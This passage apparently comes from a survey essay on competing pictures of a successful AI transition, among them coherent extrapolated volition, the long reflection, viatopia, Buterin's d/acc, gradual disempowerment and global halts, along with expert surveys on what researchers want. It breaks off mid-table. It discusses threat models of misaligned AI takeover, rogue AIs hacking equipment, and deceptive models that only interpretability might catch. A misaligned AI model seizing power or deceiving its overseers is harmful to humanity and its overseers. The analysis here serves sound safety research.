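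Yudkowsky wanted to include everybody partly so that people would have no reason to fight over the AI. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are skilled enough to build one and afraid of getting it wrong. They ask themselves what advice they would give an American atheist in the same position. Telling the atheist to obey the Qur'an would be useless, so they would say to trust a wiser version of oneself and to include the whole world. By the same reasoning, they should follow that advice themselves. The argument may persuade people who fear that they are mistaken, but it gives someone who just wants to control the world no reason to share that control.

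One objection is that a majority could impose its wishes on everyone else, so the AI should give each person their own wish instead. Yudkowsky replies that a collective process can later decide to give everyone a separate sphere. If programmers started with separate spheres, he argues, they would have to permanently decide who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another, and get this right on the first try. He adds that an infant's wishes, extrapolated in isolation, might not include growing up to be human.

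LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the more basic problem that human values may not converge however much people learn. Yudkowsky answers that the AI should leave options open wherever values don't converge. That would be safe, but if people turned out to disagree deeply about most things, the AI would do very little for them.

It is also unclear who could catch a mistake in the procedure itself, such as the extra influence for spiteful people that Cederborg describes. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", who could only approve or veto the predicted outcome. But he thought that someone from 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might be horrified by interracial marriage. Similarly, a judge from the present could veto moral progress as well as a disaster.

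Carlsmith doubts that anybody needs to build an AI with such a goal. People could ask an honest AI what they would want on reflection, and use its answers to decide which actions to allow. This would leave the decision with people, who could ask again if an answer looked wrong. It would also give a lot of power to whoever asked the questions.

### Making the world safe, then thinking for a long time

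Some philosophers would rather have humanity do this thinking itself. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord proposes that people first reach "existential security", in which the risk of an irrecoverable catastrophe is low and stays low. They would then begin a "long reflection" on what to aim for, and wait until they were fairly confident before doing anything irreversible on a large scale. They would set out to achieve humanity's full potential only after that.

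*The long reflection as the great stagnation* quotes an interview in which William MacAskill, another philosopher who has promoted the idea, imagines 10 billion people spending 10,000 years on these questions. If humanity lasted a billion years, that delay would take up only 0.001% of its future.

Safety has to come first because the reflection would last so long. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. If the risk stayed at that level for 100 centuries, humanity's chance of surviving would be (5/6)¹⁰⁰, or about one in 80 million. If people cut the risk to 0.1% per century, the chance would be about 90%.

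In principle, everybody would take part in the decision. MacAskill wants different societies to try different ways of living, with fairly free migration so people can show which they prefer. International rules might have to keep any one culture from growing strong enough to conquer the rest. He expects people at this stage to have access to vastly more intelligence than today, so AI would presumably advise them but not choose for them. They would put off settling other star systems, because whoever got there first might decide how everything there was used.

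Hanson objects that such a pause would be much more intrusive than it sounds. In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, he argues that irreversible change is an ordinary part of life, because many small local choices add up within a few decades to changes that are impractical to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take far more control than preventing nuclear war, enough to count as "world government". People might also grow used to a static world of discussion and come to think it ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

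Ord answers that security might need only minimal binding international rules, enough to keep one or two countries from endangering everybody. This works best if the rules cover a short list of actions, such as launching a sovereign AI or claiming other star systems. Ord's own examples go further, including genetic improvements to human biology and the freedom to adopt new biological forms. A government that enforced limits on these would have to watch what doctors and parents did, which is much closer to what Hanson fears.

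A commenter on *Robin Hanson on the long reflection* attributed the dispute to a difference in values, because Hanson doesn't especially want the future to be good by today's standards. That may explain why Hanson isn't drawn to the benefits, but it doesn't show that the pause would be easier to enforce or end.

People might also think worse in a world without pressure. *The long reflection as the great stagnation* argues that war and commerce have rewarded groups that understood the world, and that reasoning about physical problems trains habits useful in moral philosophy. With no growth, people could gain only at one another's expense, and would put their effort into moral propaganda. Ideas might then spread because they were fun to believe or because people suffered for rejecting them.

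MacAskill hopes that migration would test which societies were better, but a cap on the population of powerful countries could keep people out of the places they most wanted to go. The essay acknowledges that it may describe a harsher version of the idea than its supporters intend, since they don't clearly rule out economic growth. It recommends reflecting while the economy grows and people spread through space. This would maintain the pressure but give up the main point of waiting, which was to think before claiming the stars.

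### A good place to stop on the way

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one example of "viatopia." Forethought's *Viatopia* (January 2026) uses the term for a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future is. He compares society to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but can see that a good education will keep the options open.

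MacAskill wants to avoid two other approaches. One is to decide what an ideal society looks like and aim straight for it. He thinks later generations have usually found such utopias appalling. The other is what Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering", dealing with the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill sees a lot of sense in this, but superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once, and solving them one by one gives no way to choose between them. For example, people might have to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to become wiser and safer.

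MacAskill describes what a viatopia needs by borrowing from the philosopher John Rawls, who used "primary goods" for things any rational person would want, whatever their other aims, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests there are also "societal primary goods", which would benefit a society whatever future its people hoped for. His list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and gain from trade, and very low catastrophic risk. He would add conditions that help a society choose its direction, such as keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, and arranging debates so that better arguments win over time.

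This caution matters more if the best futures are hard to reach. MacAskill argues elsewhere, according to Brobin's *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (2026), that they are a very narrow target and that improving the futures in which humanity survives could be about as valuable as ensuring its survival. On that view, a society could escape extinction, become rich and still miss most of what was possible. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, a podcast interview recorded in February 2026, he also warns that locking in today's best guesses would preserve errors that nobody can yet see.

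The list is attractive partly because it leaves out the hard choices. Faster AI might bring abundance sooner but also raise catastrophic risk, so listing both "abundance" and "very low risk" as goals doesn't settle how fast to go. MacAskill also wants the structures of a viatopia to be hard to overturn, which is a modest form of lock-in. Whoever designed the debates would have a lasting influence on which arguments won. MacAskill calls the list provisional and promises more concrete proposals in later essays, so these omissions may be a fault of a first sketch rather than of the idea.

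In a reply to MacAskill, Charbel Raphael doubts that any one framework is enough. Raphael would combine many small local experiments, a budget for solving urgent problems one by one, and viatopia as a shared ideal. The shared ideal would be the hardest part, because common values usually come from history rather than design. But Raphael thinks people have deliberately agreed on shared values before, in the Charter of the United Nations.

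MacAskill also claims that almost no one has described a positive vision of life after superintelligence, and that few people even ask what happens if they succeed. Yudkowsky, Ord and others had written about it at length years earlier, though "almost no one" allows for a few exceptions. The claim is more convincing if it means that existing visions lack detail. Yudkowsky describes a procedure and Ord describes a sequence of stages, but neither says much about what governments should do with a superintelligence in its first year, and so far MacAskill hasn't either.

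### Many powers and strong defences

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, worries that any centre strong enough to protect everyone would itself be a threat. His alternative is "d/acc", short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues that people should speed up technologies that favour defence over attack and don't hand more power to a central authority. He thinks free societies do best when defence is easy, and he expects a period of war and eventually rule by the strongest when it is hard.

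He illustrates this with a pandemic in 2042. The public learns the virus's genetic sequence within a day, and people's pocket air testers get an update to detect it. Most buildings already filter their air. About 60% of people put on a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. Within two months the disease has disappeared without lockdowns.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate notice of infection by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures would cut the spread by a factor of 18 (4 × 3 × 1.5), which he thinks would stop even measles. This calculation assumes that the measures reach nearly everybody, which may be the hardest part.

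Buterin made the estimate in answer to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its worse ending, a superintelligence kills almost everyone in 2030 with a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons. Buterin notes that people in the scenario can expect cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, yet their defences hardly improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to fit buildings with filters and sensors. He adds that the defences needn't be perfect, because an AI already in a powerful position might not risk an attack that could partly fail.

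This works only if the strongest AI doesn't control every local security force, can't disable everyone's defences by hacking, and can't persuade people that they don't need to defend themselves. Buterin is unusually optimistic about defending against hacking, and expects programmers eventually to have AIs that find every serious flaw in their software before they release it. Progress will probably be slow, since people in Project Glasswing fixed flaws much more slowly than the AI found them. To protect people from persuasion, he wants everyone to have a personal AI that is loyal to them and runs on their own device.

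The objection he found most compelling came from people who expect AGI within about three years and superintelligence three years later, which would leave too little time to build all this. In *d/acc*, he responded by proposing legal liability for harm from AI, including for the owners of any equipment that a rogue AI hacks and uses. If that wasn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved them every week. Although he is committed to decentralisation, he still wants a worldwide emergency brake, with control divided among several bodies.

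Buterin wants AI to extend what people can do, and he wants to avoid creating new, self-sustaining forms of life. He would have brain-computer interfaces link people and AIs more and more closely, until superintelligence is a tight combination of both. He remains interested in keeping people in charge, and *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses "sanctuary technology", which provides safety and coordination without taking away freedom. Little in his plan is hard to undo at the start, but merging with machines might be, because people whose work and thinking depended on the link could lose a great deal by giving it up.

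### Losing influence without a takeover

A balance of power among AIs would do people little good if they had no influence in it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or any AI trying to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues think economies and governments serve human interests partly because people steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but more because these systems need people to work in them. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AIs did the work, most people would lose the income that lets them influence what companies make.

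Governments would change in a similar way. A state funded by taxes on its citizens has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies might behave the same way. It could also use AI for policing, so it would have less reason to fear protests.

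Kulveit and colleagues argue that when one institution corrects another, the problem can move somewhere else. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, citizens have enough to live on but depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Meanwhile, companies that profit from AI can use their money to influence laws and public opinion.

In the milder version, people get richer while a growing share of the economy serves purposes that have nothing to do with them. In the worse version, AIs outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford what they need to live. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this, and that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough.

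Kulveit and colleagues think people would struggle to stop AI from replacing them even if they noticed it happening, because any company or state that held back would lose to competitors that didn't. This assumes that governments can't restrain the competition, although they have often done so, for example by banning child labour. But those governments still needed their citizens. If that need made such laws possible, people have to write the rules for AI before it has replaced most of their work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as a shared assumption. A slowdown would give people more time to make rules while they still had the power to do so.

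Buterin's defences don't obviously help in this scenario, because nobody attacks. His hope of combining people with AI comes closer to an answer, but it depends on a person with an AI doing better than the AI alone. If the person only slows the AI down, the same competition will push people out of the combination.

### The future the companies describe

The heads of AI companies mostly talk about AI's benefits. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagined AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" that could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He expected it to help cure most diseases, treat mental illness and lift poor countries out of poverty. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, covered the dangers that humanity would have to get through first.

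Companies would build the AI in this future, and democratic governments would decide much of how the world used it. Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in AI, use it for military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that support the coalition. MacAskill argues in his February 2026 interview that such a coalition would be safer than any single actor. Buterin disagrees in *My response to AI 2027*, warning that if one AI dominates the world and becomes misaligned, nobody will be able to stop it. Several democracies might catch a mistake that one company would miss, but only if each could inspect the AI and refuse to use it.

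The benefits are much the same as those on Carlsmith's list. Ending most disease and making goods cheap would be valuable, but it wouldn't settle who will be in charge once people no longer earn their living by working. Amodei partly concedes this. He expected people to keep finding useful work for a while, but thought AI would eventually become so capable and cheap that the present economic system would no longer make sense. He left the design of its replacement to a wider public debate. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the public will have less influence over that design the longer the debate takes.

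### No superintelligence for the foreseeable future

Success could also mean that nobody builds superintelligence until people have very good reason to think it is safe. MIRI wants governments to enforce such a halt while still letting people use narrow AI.

Carlsmith thinks it plausible that large numbers of fast AIs only somewhat smarter than humans could supply many of the benefits of superintelligence at notably less risk. Copies of human brains running on computers, or people who had enhanced their own intelligence, might do so too, and he doesn't count either as the dangerous kind of AI. But the most cautious halts to AI development would rule out some of these options, since MIRI wouldn't want anyone to build an AI even somewhat smarter than any human.

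The main difficulty with restraint is making it last. In *d/acc*, Buterin argues that holding back technology is unstable outside totalitarian states, because whoever cheats most cleverly gets ahead. He adds that delaying useful technology does harm that is hard to overstate. He grants that the world has limited nuclear weapons fairly well so far, but he doesn't think restraint can work forever. Carlsmith also warns that people who avoid the alignment problem must either prevent superintelligence permanently or face the problem later.

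Neither of them argues against delay. Buterin thinks superintelligence would be less dangerous in ten years than in three, and less dangerous still in thirty. A halt is also easier to reverse than most alternatives, because governments that change their minds can let companies start training again. But during a halt, people would die of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured, and supporters of a halt have to believe that the danger outweighs those deaths.

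### Which pictures fit together

| Picture | Distribution of power | Reversibility | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | One AI acts for everybody, and its programmers choose how it starts | Very low after launch, unless the AI decides to replace itself | Works out what people would want and does it |
| Long reflection | Many societies live under some binding global rules | High by design, though the rules might become permanent | Advises people |
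| Viatopia | Still open, but no one should impose a final goal | High, except for the structures that protect it | Still open |
| Balance with strong defences | Many people, states and AIs hold power | High at first, lower if people merge with machines | Protects people and extends their abilities |
| Company visions of abundance | AI companies and leading democracies hold most of it | Falls as people come to depend on AI | Does research and, eventually, most work |
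| No superintelligence | Governments enforce a limit together | High, because they can lift the limit | Serves as a limited tool |

Several of these outcomes could follow one another. Governments could hold back superintelligence for some decades while people built Buterin's defences, and the result might well count as a viatopia. A long reflection could come next, and its participants might eventually choose to launch an AI that carried out humanity's extrapolated wishes. At almost any point in this sequence, people could enjoy much of the abundance Amodei describes.

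The order matters, though. A sovereign AI might conclude that humanity wanted a long reflection and protect people while they held one, but they would be reflecting under a power they couldn't remove. If people reflect first, they can still decide never to build a sovereign AI. Buterin's balance is incompatible with a sovereign AI, because the balance depends on nobody being able to overpower everyone else.

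Buterin's balance is also hard to reconcile with the strictest version of the long reflection. If many independent powers each have unbreakable defences, nobody can stop one of them from launching ships to other stars. Ord and MacAskill would need every power to agree to wait, or a central authority strong enough to make them wait.

A halt and the companies' plans are compatible only if the companies' AIs stay below the limit. Even then, the limit might be too high to preserve human influence, because gradual disempowerment requires AIs that do most jobs better and more cheaply than people, and these needn't be superintelligent. A treaty that banned superintelligence but let companies automate everything else could prevent a takeover and still leave most people with little say in what happened next.

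## How far researchers agree on what success means

Only a few writers have described futures like these, and it is hard to tell how many other researchers want any of them. Researchers might agree on which disasters to avoid, how to avoid them, or what kind of world they hope to reach, but agreement on one doesn't guarantee agreement on the others. Yudkowsky and Christiano, for example, both want to prevent an AI takeover but disagree about how to do it.

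### What to avoid

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A much larger survey seems to find less concern. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, and only 3% prioritized existential risks.

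These results are compatible, because a researcher can think a danger deserves attention without making it their top priority. Much of the concern in Field's survey seems to have been mild, since 43% of respondents agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Because 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Field's sample may also lean towards concern, because only about one in ten of the 1,090 people who got the email replied, and those already interested in safety had more reason to reply.

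People who work on AI safety are more worried, though not all about the same disaster. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked how AI was most likely to cause an existential catastrophe. Seven accepted, at least to some degree, the scenario of a misaligned AI taking over, and two explicitly rejected it. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1% and the chance of permanent, extreme inequality at about 5%. Gillian Hadfield worried that AIs in banking and law might not follow society's rules, which would destroy trust in these institutions and make the economy collapse. Daniel Filan imagined AIs running an economy that barely needed people, who would end up in something like a wildlife preserve in Australia.

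In February 2026, 59 people invited to a conference on existential risk answered a survey about where extra effort should go. Of these, 43 wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power. On average, respondents wanted slightly less work on misaligned AI, though this came almost entirely from those who didn't expect AGI until after 2032. Respondents may have thought the danger from people was more neglected, not greater. A critic complained that the organisers had invited like-minded people and recommended essays arguing for this change. One organiser replied that attendees' votes had soon decided which essays got the most attention.

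Researchers working separately have drawn up similar lists of dangers. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, compares nine strategies by how well they would prevent a takeover by misaligned AI, a war caused by competition over AI, and a concentration of power in a few hands. Barnett and Scher's four disasters are much the same, with misuse added. The evidence is fairly good that specialists in AI safety share roughly this list, but weaker that they rank the dangers in the same order. The much larger group of people who build or study AI mostly worry about other things.

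### The route

McLean also asked the 17 experts to imagine a world where the AI safety community's efforts had prevented an existential catastrophe from AI, and to say what the community had done.

| What the community did | Respondents in favour | Objections |
|---|---|---|
| Developed technical solutions | 8 | |
| Got AI regulation passed | 7 | 2 were not enthusiastic |
| Spread a safety mindset among AI developers | 6 | |
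| Improved basic understanding of AI | 4 | |
| Slowed AI development | 3 | 1 was against |

These counts are minimums. McLean worked from a standard list of questions but changed the wording over time, and the conversations didn't all cover the same topics. A count of four means at least four people held the view and thought it important enough to mention. The other 13 may have agreed, disagreed or never thought about it, so the counts don't measure what percentage of the field holds a view.

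The figures for slowing AI depended heavily on the question. Later in the interviews, McLean asked what mistakes the AI safety community had made. Three respondents named campaigning for a pause, and only one favoured a pause. The answers may have differed partly because regulation can slow AI without a declared pause. Alex Turner, for instance, would have liked a slower natural pace but opposed the proposals to pause, which he saw as a panicked response to baseless theories.

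McLean chose the experts for their seniority and their variety of opinion and background, and partly because they were easy to reach. Many of them criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI took part because none of the staff McLean approached was available. Since MIRI made a worldwide halt its top priority in 2023, its staff would probably have increased the number of respondents in favour of slowing AI.

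Pivotal acts are not among the respondents' main answers. The closest idea came from one respondent, who suggested that if the first five or so AGIs were aligned well enough, they might stop a sixth, unaligned one from seizing power. Filan was sceptical, and Byrnes has similar doubts about relying on good AGIs for defence.

Many of the answers are compatible. Five of the eight people who emphasised technical solutions had thorough safety tests in mind, and the most common proposal for regulation was to make developers test new models before release. Two respondents suggested demonstrating what models can do to win support for higher standards, and these demonstrations would use some of the same tests. People who trust companies and people who trust only the law could therefore both support better testing.

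Researchers might still disagree about which tests to rely on. Six respondents were most excited by mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal workings, but two opposed prioritizing it. Evan Hubinger considered it essential because he thought no other method could reliably rule out deception. Ajeya Cotra wanted a larger share of the work to go into testing models from the outside. She thought this might get developers up to 85% of what they need, whereas interpretability might require breakthroughs there wasn't time for.

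Respondents also differed over who should act. Holly Elmore wanted to inform the public so that voters would push governments to regulate AI companies. She condemned attempts to shape the first AGI through private deals with those companies. Ngo thought the AI safety movement put too much effort into gaining money and influence, which made outsiders distrust it. Critch raised a similar objection to companies that plan pivotal acts. Ngo preferred to improve people's understanding of AI and mostly tried not to predict how this would help.

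More recent evidence on the route is thin. In 2025 about 30 people voted in *Poll on De/Accelerating AI* on LessWrong. The most popular measure was an immediate pause if the whole world joined, while a pause by one country had almost no net support. They also strongly favoured pausing after a major disaster, or if AI began to greatly speed up AI research. So few volunteers may not represent even LessWrong's readers, who are unusually worried about AI. In September 2026 the heads of four leading AI companies also backed a slower pace but did not agree on how slow.

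Delaney and colleagues instead asked which policies would help under each of their nine strategies. Almost all the strategies would benefit if AI companies protected their systems better against hackers. A larger American lead over China would be less useful in strategies that depend on a balance of power between countries. This comparison rests on the authors' own judgement, so it shows which policies people could agree on, but not whether they actually agree.

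The evidence suggests that people in AI safety agree on a few useful measures, such as testing and security, but not on a plan. This evidence is only moderately strong because the interview studies are small and old. It shows more clearly that people disagree about pausing than how large the disagreement is.

### The destination

Someone could fully answer McLean's question about averting catastrophe without saying what kind of world survived. Karnofsky had noticed this gap in thinking about success before the interviews. In *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (2022), he saw "a big vacuum when it comes to well-thought-through visions" of a realistic best-case transition to very powerful AI. He thought a good vision could quickly win support from AI companies and perhaps from governments, and that this would easily be worth billions of dollars.

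Karnofsky found it daunting to picture a good transition even if alignment took little effort or money and the people running AI companies wanted what was best for the world. He asked whether selling aligned AI like any other product would lead to a good outcome. If people could create digital minds that deserved to have their interests considered, somebody would have to decide who could create them and how voting would work for them, since without a limit anyone could create as many new voters as they liked. He guessed that fewer than ten people were working on such questions.

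In June 2022, four months after Karnofsky's post, Hobbhahn, Räuker and colleagues tried to fill part of the gap with *What success looks like*, which sketched six ways the arrival of transformative AI (AI that drastically changes the world) might go well.

| Scenario | What happens | How plausible the authors found it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | AIs come to understand human values and don't try to gain influence | They would like it to be true but didn't think it likely |
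| Many measures together | Tests, monitoring, off switches and regulation catch each failure | More plausible than easy alignment, though it could fail in many ways |
| Accident and regulation | An AI causes a stock market crash, and governments restrict advanced AI | Somewhat unlikely, but more likely than either of the scenarios above |
| Alignment by chance | The first transformative AI happens to be aligned and helps to align later ones | Unlikely, because people would need luck and also a way to stop every unaligned AI |
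| Cooperation between the US and China | The great powers restrict and inspect AI until international projects can align it | Possible only if all the relevant powers are very willing to cooperate and can restrain the rest |
| An Apollo Project for AI | One state gets far enough ahead to invest in safety and persuade others to stop | Possible only with enough interest and money from states, and a big enough lead seemed somewhat unlikely |

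Hobbhahn and colleagues did not call any of the six scenarios likely. They doubted the accident scenario because AI is so useful that governments would struggle to regulate it jointly and effectively. Governments' response to the 2026 Hugging Face hack supports their doubt so far.

The scenarios describe how people might escape disaster, and most end soon after that. In the scenario with many measures, people have more leisure and there are several breakthroughs in the life sciences. In the Apollo Project, the leading state agrees to a compromise with other countries on unspecified political goals. A reader of the post commented that a stable failure is easy to imagine, because human extinction would probably be permanent, but that it is harder to say what would make a success stable.

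The research group Convergence Analysis argues for describing the goal of AI governance in positive terms. But the goal it names is existential security, as in Ord's plan, lasting either forever or long enough for humanity to plan its future carefully. On this definition, success may only mean that humanity has time to decide what future it wants. MIRI's 2017 strategy similarly postpones that decision, so people who want very different futures can support either approach.

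MacAskill, Buterin and others have since described more of what they hope for. But no survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked researchers directly which future they want. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked which areas of research on AI reliability and security looked most promising. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared the opinions of 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public on topics such as AI's benefits and risks, art, consciousness and copyright. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that most earlier surveys asked researchers to predict when AI would pass some threshold or how likely a catastrophe was.

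Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* asked about "theories of victory", or ways the transition to advanced AI might go well. Rethink Priorities sent the survey to 229 people it believed to be knowledgeable about AI governance. The organization shares a summary of the results only on request, so the public has learned little from the survey about what these people agree on.

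In the summer of 2024, University College London ran the survey that came closest to asking AI researchers what future they want. Its report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), lists understanding researchers' values and "visions for the future of AI" among the aims. According to Tech Brew (2025), 75% of the researchers named wider access to education as a potential benefit, 72% easier jobs, 57% better access to healthcare and 55% help with household tasks. Almost any of the proposed futures could provide these benefits, whoever was in charge. For example, a sovereign AI could provide excellent healthcare, and so could doctors using narrow AI under a worldwide halt.

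Field came closer to the question of what success means by asking when people should build AGI, defined in the survey as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents could choose never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible. They showed little agreement within or between professions. Most of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", but there were at most about ten of them, and most had taken part in the same fellowship.

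The LessWrong voters wanted a worldwide pause, but they also strongly rejected the idea that AGI should never be built. So even people who are very worried about AGI may mostly want it eventually. That would be agreement about the long-term goal, and it would rule out a permanent ban. The evidence so far comes from only about 40 people, few of them chosen at random.

Field also found that 77% of respondents had at most heard the name of coherent extrapolated volition, one of the oldest detailed proposals for what an AI should aim at, so most respondents couldn't have had an informed opinion about it. If other visions of the future are equally obscure, a survey that asked about them by name would mostly measure what respondents had read.

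There are also signs of deeper disagreement. In Field's survey, 57% agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may have welfare that people should care about, and 21% disagreed. If AIs can suffer, a world where billions of them do all the work could be terrible even if every human were rich. Someone who is sure AIs can't suffer might call the same world a complete success.

Some of the 59 people surveyed in February 2026 seem to have differed on which outcomes count as success and which as disaster. The survey asked for the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100, and the median answer was 25%. One respondent would not say humanity had lost power if humans as they are today had disappeared, as long as what people would want on reflection still had a major influence. Another thought that giving up control would probably end badly, whatever alignment methods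 people used. Two people could therefore give the same probability even if one hoped for a future the other feared. This weakens the evidence that researchers agree on what to avoid.

Vague wording can hide such differences. For *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?*, which the research group CaML meant as an initial probe, a panel of 14 researchers rated 14 statements on an 11-point scale. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) invited forum readers to rate statements that a panel had already seen. One statement was that if animals still exist after AGI, their suffering will not persist.

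One reader thought the only way to end all animal suffering would be to wipe out animal life. Another suggested moving animals into pleasant environments run by AI and controlling their reproduction. The first reader answered that this would destroy what most people call nature. Tidmarsh explained that people could agree with the statement if they expected major action against factory farming and suffering in the wild. Although the statement was a prediction, the readers were arguing about what a good future would contain. Another reader said his answers to the polls could range from strong agreement to strong disagreement, depending on the definitions.

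The evidence on what researchers would count as success is very weak, and it doesn't show that they are deeply divided. Those who have published detailed visions disagree, but few researchers have published one, and many of the others may not have made up their minds. A commenter on *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* had the impression, without much confidence, that opinions varied widely on how good the future would be even if people aligned AI.

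A more useful survey would describe several futures in plain words, without using their names, including who would hold power in each and what people could still change. It would ask respondents which futures they could accept, as well as which they liked best. People with incompatible ideals might all accept a few decades without superintelligence, and a survey that asked only for their favourite future would miss this.

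## Whether the lack of a shared picture holds back alignment work

Two alignment researchers can agree on every fact about a project and still disagree about whether it is worth doing, because they want the AI for different jobs. If this happens, the lack of a shared picture of success does harm now, long before anyone has to choose a future. Researchers and funders judge a project by whether it helps solve the alignment problem, but what counts as a solution depends on what the AI has to do, how powerful it must be and what it will compete against.

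*What is it to solve the alignment problem?* calls the usual standard for a solution hazy and divides any safety goal into six parts. Developers must decide what the AI should be capable of, what it must never do, and what work people should be able to get from it. They must also decide how well it must compete with less careful AIs, how sure they need to be that they have succeeded, and whether their methods must still work on more capable AIs.

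Suppose a researcher finds a way to make an AI safe, but it halves the AI's speed. That is an excellent result under a worldwide halt or for a developer with a long lead. But if dozens of companies are competing, most customers will buy the faster AI, and the method will protect almost nobody.

Anthropic's public statements reflect two very different standards for success in AI safety. Davis reports in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved* that this title is the first of five aims in a charter the company published in October 2026. Anthropic ends its discussion of that aim by regretting that safeguards against misuse sometimes get in the way of legitimate researchers. In September, Hubinger had said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, and even completely fixing the safeguards would not necessarily produce one.

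### Five success stories

A 2019 Alignment Forum post collected five "success stories" that its author had heard from AI safety researchers and compared what each would require.

The "sovereign singleton" is a sovereign AI that takes over the world, and the "pivotal tool" is a task AI or question-answering AI that people use for one decisive act. A "corrigible contender" has no long-term goals of its own. It does what its user currently wants and competes for resources and influence with other people's AIs, some of which may be unaligned.

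In the fourth story, the great powers limit AI to give researchers time to make powerful AI safe. Meanwhile, an "interim quality-of-life improver", a limited and fairly safe AI, cures diseases and solves other pressing problems. In the last story, a leading project uses "research assistants" to extend its lead, by having them either do research or earn money for more computing power.

| | Sovereign singleton | Pivotal tool | Corrigible contender | Interim improver | Research assistant |
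|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy of the AI | High | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Difficulty of the safety research | Very high | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Reliance on people being safe | Low | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Lead needed over other AIs | High | High | None | None | Low |
| Can the AI be weaker for the sake of safety? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Somewhat |
| Needs strong global coordination | No | No | No | Yes | No |
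| Only a few people have access | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The ratings for difficulty and reliance on people are the author's guesses, and a commenter disputed several cells. Still, the comparison explains why researchers can misunderstand each other. Someone working towards a pivotal tool could gladly accept a method that halves an AI's speed, but someone working towards a corrigible contender would have to reject it. The pivotal tool needs easier research than the sovereign but relies much more on the people who control it.

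The last two stories also describe intermediate stages. The research assistant helps people reach one of the other outcomes, and the interim improver makes life better while they wait. Even a single story can leave room for disagreement. The researcher credited with inspiring the fourth one said he had left open how much global coordination it would need, since a safe AI might turn out to be fully competitive.

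One commenter thought alignment research was at such an early stage that most technical work could contribute to most of the stories. Someone replied that a lot of research makes sense mainly within one story, such as the design of safe question-answering AIs, whose main use would be as a pivotal tool.

### One project, four goals

The goal can matter a lot, for example in a project on checking alignment research done by AIs. Researchers might hide errors in a body of this research, count the errors that people and other AIs find, and look for ways to find more.

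This work is essential if people plan to improve AI research assistants step by step, because each assistant helps to align the next and can pass on its mistakes. Suppose reaching a superintelligence takes ten steps, each with a 95% chance of being sound. The chance that all ten are sound is then about 60% (0.95¹⁰). Better checking that raised the chance to 99% per step would raise the total to about 90%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats errors at different steps as independent.

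If the goal is an AI that performs one bounded, decisive task, the project is useful but replaceable. Its results would help if AIs did the research needed to build that AI. But people could do that research themselves, and they would then mostly need to check the AI's plan for the task, which might involve brain scanning or nanotechnology.

For a sovereign AI, the project matters but would help least with the hardest part, which is giving the AI the right goal from the start. To hide known errors in an account of what humanity ultimately wants, someone would first have to know the correct account.

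Under a long halt, learning to check AI-written alignment research would hardly matter. Carlsmith writes in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* that MIRI's leaders favour a global pause followed by work to enhance human researchers. In that plan, people would do the alignment research, and inspectors would need better ways to check chips. Checking AI-written research would matter again only if governments later allowed AIs to do the research.

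Invented scores out of 10 for the project under each goal can illustrate how this affects funding. Funder A expects research assistants to be the route that matters, and funder B expects a halt.

| Goal | Value of the project | Funder A's weight | Funder B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
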